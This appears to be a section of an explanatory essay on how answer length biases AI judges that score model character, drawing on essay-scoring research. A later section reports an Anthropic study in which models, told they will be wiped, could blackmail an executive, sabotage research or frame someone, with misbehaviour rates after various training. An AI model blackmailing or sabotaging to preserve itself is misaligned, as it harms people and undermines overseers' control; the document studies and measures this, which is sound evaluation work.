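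### Telling the judge to ignore length

A developer can also change the judge's instructions instead of the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length and focus on the quality of the information. CALM's published prompt for paired comparisons includes a similar line, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," but padding still changed some verdicts. Ye and colleagues don't report the same test without that line, so we can't tell how much it helped.

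Judges can identify verbosity bias and still be affected by it. When Ye and colleagues asked two judge models to look for biases in judging tasks, GPT-4-Turbo identified verbosity bias in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of them. Both still changed some verdicts when responses were padded.

Instructing a judge to discount length could also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* found that attempts to reduce length bias in reward models can create the opposite bias, so that a model scores a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A judge scoring reflectiveness might similarly mark a response down for each consideration it adds.

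To check for this, the developer needs both padded and elaborated answers. In the hypothetical example, the base model's answers scored 5.0 at 200 words, 5.8 when padded to 400 words and 6.6 when elaborated to 400. An instruction that removed only the length bias would lower the padded answers to 5.0 and the elaborated ones to 5.8. If the elaborated answers fell to 5.2 instead, the judge would also be withholding credit for content.

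### Hiding the reasoning

Removing one kind of text can show whether a judge has been rewarding it. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied voice assistants that keep reasoning while they listen and speak. Li and Shi ran the original Qwen3-8B model and six versions they had trained further through 120 scripted conversations, once with this reasoning and once without it. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read transcripts that included the reasoning, although a user would hear only the speech. The judge scored all seven models 2.6 to 8.4% higher when they reasoned.

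Li and Shi then removed the reasoning from the transcripts and had the same judge score them again. They report that most of the advantage disappeared for six of the seven versions, but in their detailed results it became negative for those six and shrank from 8.2% to 1.0% for the seventh. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all seven versions lower when they reasoned, even with the reasoning visible.

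Hiding the reasoning shortened the transcripts and lowered the scores, but the amount of text removed hardly mattered. The original model produced about 1,190 tokens of reasoning per response, and its score fell from 3.98 to 3.57 when the reasoning was hidden. One of the trained versions produced only about 180 tokens, and its score fell just as much, from 4.13 to 3.71. The scores seem to have depended more on whether reasoning was present than on how much there was, so a correction based on word counts would have missed most of the problem.

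The six trained versions also spoke 6 to 18% fewer words when they reasoned, which could partly explain their lower scores once the reasoning was hidden. The lower scores may also be deserved, because all six met fewer of the 688 factual requirements that Li and Shi had listed before seeing any output. Hiding the reasoning removed one source of error but did not make the judge accurate. The original model's score is harder to explain, since the judge still scored it 2.7% lower when it reasoned, even though it spoke 24% more and met slightly more requirements (74% against 70%).

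For a trait score, the developer should probably hide from the judge any thinking trace that users never see, unless the developer wants to measure the trace itself. Reasoning in the answer is different, because removing the stated assumption and the doubt from the short reply about the novel would remove the reflectiveness that the judge is supposed to score.

### Both models at both lengths

To divide a gain between training and length, the developer needs scores for both models at both lengths. In the hypothetical example, the base model scored 5.0 with 200-word answers and the trained model 7.0 with 400-word answers. Suppose the developer now asks the base model for 400 words and the trained model for 200, and the judge gives 6.2 and 5.9. (The 5.9 replaces the 5.4 assumed earlier, so this trained model is better at being brief.)

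| | 200 words | 400 words | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Trained model | 5.9 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Gain from training | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

There are two ways to get from 5.0 to 7.0. If we change the model first and the length second, training adds 0.9 points and length adds 1.1. If we change the length first, length adds 1.2 and training adds 0.8. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the usual compromise is to average them:

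training's share = (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85

length's share = (1.2 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.15

The shares add up to the full 2.0 points. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among the people who produced it.

The order matters because the effect of extra words on the score depends on which model writes them. Here the two orders differ by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each average in the grid has a standard error of about 0.11. The difference between the orders combines all four averages, so if these are independent, its standard error is about 0.21.

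In other cases the average would hide the most important result. Suppose the base model gains almost nothing from extra length and the trained model can't show its reflection in 200 words, so both new scores are 5.2. Training then adds 0.2 points at 200 words and 1.8 at 400. Averaging credits training and length with 1.0 point each, although neither achieves much without the other. The developer should publish all four scores along with the shares.

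Answers that miss their target length can also distort the grid. If the trained model's "200-word" answers actually averaged 250 words, its 1.1-point gain from length came from only 150 extra words, or about 0.0073 points per word. If that rate also holds for shorter answers, the model would score about 5.5 at a true 200 words, and the gain from training at that length would be about 0.5 points instead of 0.9.

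### Separating padding from elaboration

The 1.15 points attributed to length aren't all bias. When the developer asks for 400 words, each model may use the extra space for considerations and doubts that a fair judge would reward. The grid measures how much of the gain depends on longer answers, but not what the models put in them.

A padding-only condition can separate the two parts. The developer takes the 200-word answers from both models, adds filler until they reach 400 words, and has the same judge score them. The results might be:

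| | 200 words | Padded to 400 | Written at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Trained model | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Padding adds 0.8 points for the base model and 0.7 for the trained one, an average of 0.75. The answers that each model wrote at 400 words score 0.4 points higher than its padded ones. The 1.15 points attributed to length are therefore 0.75 points of length bias and 0.40 of elaboration. Elaboration and the 0.85 points attributed to training add up to a deserved gain of 1.25 out of 2.0 points.

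This calculation assumes that the judge gives the same undeserved bonus to 200 words of filler as to 200 words of real content. The assumption fails if the filler is too crude. If the developer just repeated sentences and the judge disliked the repetition, the padded base answers might score 4.8. Length bias would then appear slightly negative, and the whole benefit of longer answers would look like elaboration. Filler that contains a useful thought causes the opposite error, because the developer would count the judge's fair reward for it as bias. The developer can guard against both errors by using two or three kinds of filler and having readers check, without seeing the scores, that none of it adds anything relevant to the trait.

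## Do the essay-scoring lessons hold for model character?

None of the character studies described above includes a padding test of this kind, so predictions about how length affects character scores still rest largely on essay research. In both essay and character scoring, a rater reads open-ended text and turns an overall impression into a number on a broad scale, with no answer key to check it against. Essay scores usually rise with length under these conditions, so we should expect character scores to do the same unless something about models or AI judges prevents it.

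### Two traits or one?

Raters in both fields also tend to give several scores to one text. From 2016, students taking a redesigned SAT essay had 50 minutes to analyse how an author builds an argument in a passage, and two raters scored each essay separately for reading, analysis and writing. *Validity of SAT® Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores with the college grades of 183,460 students. The correlations, adjusted because colleges admit a narrower range of students than take the test, were 0.39 for reading, 0.41 for analysis and 0.42 for writing.

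Together, the three scores had a correlation of 0.45 with grades. They accounted for 20% of the variance in grades, compared with 18% for the writing score alone, so the other two added little. Students who are good at one of the three skills may tend to be good at the others, or each rater's overall impression may have influenced all three scores. Length may be part of that impression, as it seems to have been for the six TOEFL traits, but Marini and colleagues didn't measure it.

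Reflectiveness and value-grounding scores could overlap in the same way. If a developer reports that training raised both by 1.5 points, that might be one finding rather than two, and it might mostly reflect response length.

To check, the developer could have a judge score several hundred answers from one model, with a separate request for each trait so that one score can't influence the other. Suppose that, among answers to the same question, length correlates with reflectiveness at 0.75 and with value-grounding at 0.60. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.45 between the two traits. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for length is only 0.09, so length explains almost all of the relationship between the scores. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.47, so the scores share something besides length.

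A low partial correlation could mean that the judge measures two distinct traits, or that only noise remains after controlling for length. A second judge can help distinguish these two cases. If the two judges still agree about reflectiveness among answers of equal length, their scores depend on more than length and noise.

Small edits give a more direct test. In the short reply about the friend's novel, a 12-word sentence gives the value behind the advice, and a 22-word sentence states an assumption and a doubt about it. Replacing the first with filler of equal length should lower the value-grounding score and hardly affect reflectiveness, while replacing the second should lower reflectiveness and hardly affect value grounding. If each edit lowers both scores equally, both probably reflect one overall impression of the reply. If neither edit lowers either score, the judge isn't responding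 to the content that defines the traits.

### Writing without a time limit

The best defence of the link between length and essay scores is that fluent writers produce more good sentences in 25 minutes. This doesn't carry over to models. A model can write 400 words in seconds, and it can answer in 100 words or 1,000. Its usual length depends mostly on its training and the prompt, so length is weak evidence of its ability. The other defence, that longer answers contain more of what should count, still applies, but a developer has to show that this is true of the answers being scored.

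Length could also matter less for models because they have no time limit. In Perelman's comparison, length explained far less of the variance in scores when students had more time. If time pressure caused most of the correlation, character scores might follow length only weakly. But time pressure can't be the only cause, because several of Soumik's judges preferred padded answers to the originals even though there was no time limit.

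How much length should count also depends on the kind of text. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that a five-paragraph argument needs a certain scope, while readers expect an email to be concise. They suggest that their trainee teachers may have valued length less than the professionals did partly because the trainees were used to classroom tasks with looser time limits, while the professionals had been trained to value length in this kind of essay. A reply to somebody worried about a friend's novel is arguably closer to an email than to an exam essay. A judge that scores reflectiveness by exam-essay standards will favor replies that are too long, so its instructions should describe the kind of answer a user would want.

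### Many students, few models

Essay researchers can usually find exceptions to the rule that longer essays score higher. Fleckenstein and colleagues chose the essays for their experiment from a pool of 1,308. Of the 429 short essays in the pool, 22 had a high score, and of the 437 long ones, 15 had a low score. Such cases are rare, but they help separate length from quality.

A character study may compare only two writers, the base model and the trained one. If the trained model writes about twice as much on every question, there are no pairs of similar-length answers to compare. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because even 5,000 would only give more precise averages for the same two models.

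Adding models makes a real correlation easier to detect, but only slowly. With five models, the correlation between average length and average score must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the 14 models in *MoReBench*, it must exceed 0.53. For the 2,820 SAT essays that Kobrin and colleagues studied, a correlation of 0.04 is enough. The thresholds for models should be even higher, because models from one company share training methods and habits and aren't really independent cases.

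However, developers can more easily run the kind of length experiment that Kobrin and colleagues could only propose. A model can answer the same question many times, at any length, without getting tired or remembering its earlier answers.

### Coaching and training

Critics of essay tests worry that students learn tricks that raise their scores without improving their writing. Hardison and Sackett (2008), in *Use of Writing Samples on Standardized Tests*, randomly assigned first-year college students to nine hours of coaching in rules for test essays or to a control group. After an adjustment for earlier performance, the coached students scored higher on a new test essay and on a piece in a different genre. This suggests they learned something about writing in general, though some tricks may impress raters in both genres.

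Padding essays with stock phrases, or "shell language", doesn't seem to have helped students much either. Bejar and colleagues used a program to find GRE essays with shell language and had raters rescore some of them. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The original raters had been somewhat lenient, but apparently not towards shell language in particular.

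These results are reassuring about students, but they probably understate the risk for models. A student who writes 12 words a minute and has three minutes to spare can add 36 words. In the hypothetical example, padding adds 0.8 points per 200 words, so those 36 words would add about 0.14 points. A model has no such limit, so it can add 200 words to every answer and gain the full 0.8 points each time.

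Training also repeats the reward far more often than coaching does. Suppose a judge ranks several answers to each question, and a slight bias toward length makes its top-ranked answers a little longer than the rest. If each round of training lengthens the model's answers by 5%, they will double in length after about 14 rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the bias is too small to notice in any single comparison. Perelman's nonsense essays are a closer parallel to training than ordinary coaching is, because he wrote them to suit one scoring program.

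### Do essay scores predict grades?

Testing organisations show that a score means something partly by comparing it with an outside criterion, a measure that the raters didn't produce. For the SAT essay, the usual criterion is college grades.

In Marini and colleagues' data, students with a writing score of 3 (on a scale from 2 to 8) had an average first-year grade of 2.53, and those with a 7 had 3.36. Without the adjustment for admissions, however, the correlations between the essay scores and first-year grades were only 0.21 to 0.22. The three essay scores also added little to high school grades and the SAT's reading and writing section, raising their combined adjusted correlation with first-year grades from 0.61 to 0.62. For grades in English and writing courses, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

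This shows that the essay scores measure something relevant to college, but not whether the part of the score that varies with length contributes to the prediction. Kobrin and colleagues' data on the earlier SAT provide a little evidence on that question. The writing section combined the essay with 49 multiple-choice questions. Word count correlated with the essay score at 0.62 and with the whole section score at 0.42, while the essay and section scores correlated at 0.73. These figures imply a partial correlation of about −0.06 between word count and the section score, holding the essay score constant. Among students with equal essay scores, those who wrote more therefore tended to do very slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions.

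We would expect a positive figure if length revealed skill that the raters had missed, and a negative one if they over-rewarded length, because a long essay would then need less quality to reach the same score. The figure is negative, which suggests length bias, but it is tiny, and multiple-choice questions don't test how well someone develops an argument.

*Exploring Relationships Between Writing & Broader Outcomes With Automated Writing Evaluation* (Burstein, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to testing whether length predicts grades. It analyzes essays that 929 college students wrote as part of a 45-minute writing test. Essay length and human ratings together explained only 4% of the variance in college grades. Length alone can't explain more than the two together, so its correlation with grades was at most about 0.2. The same two measures explained 21% of the variance in scores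 on a critical thinking test. Grades are a noisy measure because they depend on effort, choice of courses and each college's standards, and the students came from more than 33 colleges.

A score can also predict grades without measuring writing quality. *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success* (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, 2014) analysed admission essays by 25,975 students, counting only small words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Students who used more articles and prepositions and fewer pronouns and auxiliary verbs got better grades. The correlation was about 0.20, nearly as high as the unadjusted correlations for the SAT essay. The measure uses percentages of all words, so it doesn't directly reward length. A judge asked to score reflectiveness might likewise predict good behaviour by responding to a style that happens to accompany that behaviour, rather than to reflectiveness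 itself.

A developer who reports only that an AI judge agrees with people has shown less than one who also compares the judge's scores with other evidence of character. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, compared GRE essay scores with other signs of writing skill, including grades in courses that required writing and samples of coursework. Scores from human raters and from the e-rater program both correlated modestly with these measures, though e-rater's correlations were somewhat weaker. In an earlier study they review, a different program agreed with human raters more closely than the raters agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.65).

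### Behaviour as an outside criterion

For model character, the natural outside criterion is what a model does. A long account of honesty can impress a judge, but it doesn't change whether the model has deceived someone.

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour this way in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put models in fictional situations where a harmful act would serve the model's goal. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that a company plans to wipe it and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. In the other two, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests after training on different data.

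| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model avoids the harmful act | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

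The researchers got the answers with more ethical reasoning by adding an instruction to the prompt, for example to acknowledge uncertainty and act transparently, and removing it before training. The model always avoided the harmful act in the first two datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from how the answers explained or reached the decision.

Longer answers could still be part of the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, but they describe no control for the length of the answers. If the instruction made answers longer, the model trained on more text and also learned to write more before acting.

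The advice dataset is good evidence against the first possibility, because 3 million tokens had as much effect as 85 million. It doesn't rule out the second. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrites the advice to fit the constitution better, misaligned behaviour rose to 19%. They don't say whether rewriting also lengthened the advice. One reply they chose at random is about 570 words long.

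The two printed excerpts from the first kind of dataset suggest a difference in content. The excerpt without the added instruction has about 170 words, mostly on boats, competitors and goals, and near the end it gives a brief reason for refusing sabotage. The one with the instruction has about 110 words, mostly on obligations and proper channels. These are excerpts from answers to different situations, so we can't tell from them which dataset had longer answers overall.

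If length did contribute, it wouldn't be length bias as defined here, because no judge was rewarding the extra words. A model that writes more before acting may have more chance to notice a problem, which would be a real benefit. But the improvement would then come partly from deliberation in general rather than from ethical reasoning. A third dataset, with answers as long as the ethical ones but the extra reasoning spent on practical details, could separate the two. If training on it left misaligned behaviour near 15%, ethical content would be the better explanation.

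### Do judged answers track behaviour?

Another experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* is closer to the SAT study. The researchers trained experimental models on different collections of documents about Claude's constitution. Models that scored higher on open-ended questions about the constitution blackmailed less often. So did models that scored higher on recalling facts from it, and response length should affect recall scores less.

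This is encouraging, since the documents didn't cover the blackmail test. But the collections also differed in size, and larger ones led to less blackmail. More training could have improved both results and also lengthened the answers, so the open-ended score could still be biased by length. Similarly, SAT essay scores predicted grades, but that didn't show that the raters treated length fairly.

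A developer with dozens of such models could test for length bias by adding answer length to the comparison. Suppose two versions both score 7.0 for value-grounding, one with 200-word answers and the other with 400-word answers. If 0.8 points of the second version's score are a reward for padding, its score should be 6.2, and it should behave worse than the first. Among models with equal scores, those with longer answers would then misbehave more. Similarly, among students with equal SAT essay scores, those who had written more had slightly lower multiple-choice scores. The developer would also have to account for the amount of training, which could hide the pattern among models.

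The behaviour test must also use situations unlike those in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on situations much like the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, the question for a coached student is whether their writing also improves in another genre. McCaffrey, Zhang and Burstein (2022) studied both test essays and coursework and, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, found that different aspects of writing appear in each. A model's answers to questions about values may likewise be only a partial guide to how it behaves as an agent.

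Whether a model commits blackmail is a more natural criterion for value-grounding than for reflectiveness. For reflectiveness, a developer could check whether a model's stated doubts affect what it does next. In the short reply about the novel, the model says that the questioner's taste may be a poor guide if they dislike the genre. If the questioner then confirms that they dislike it, a reflective model should become less confident that the novel is weak and change its advice. In the long reply, the model names no assumption that could turn out to be false, so a judge that scored this reply higher would be favouring the one that gives the developer less to test.
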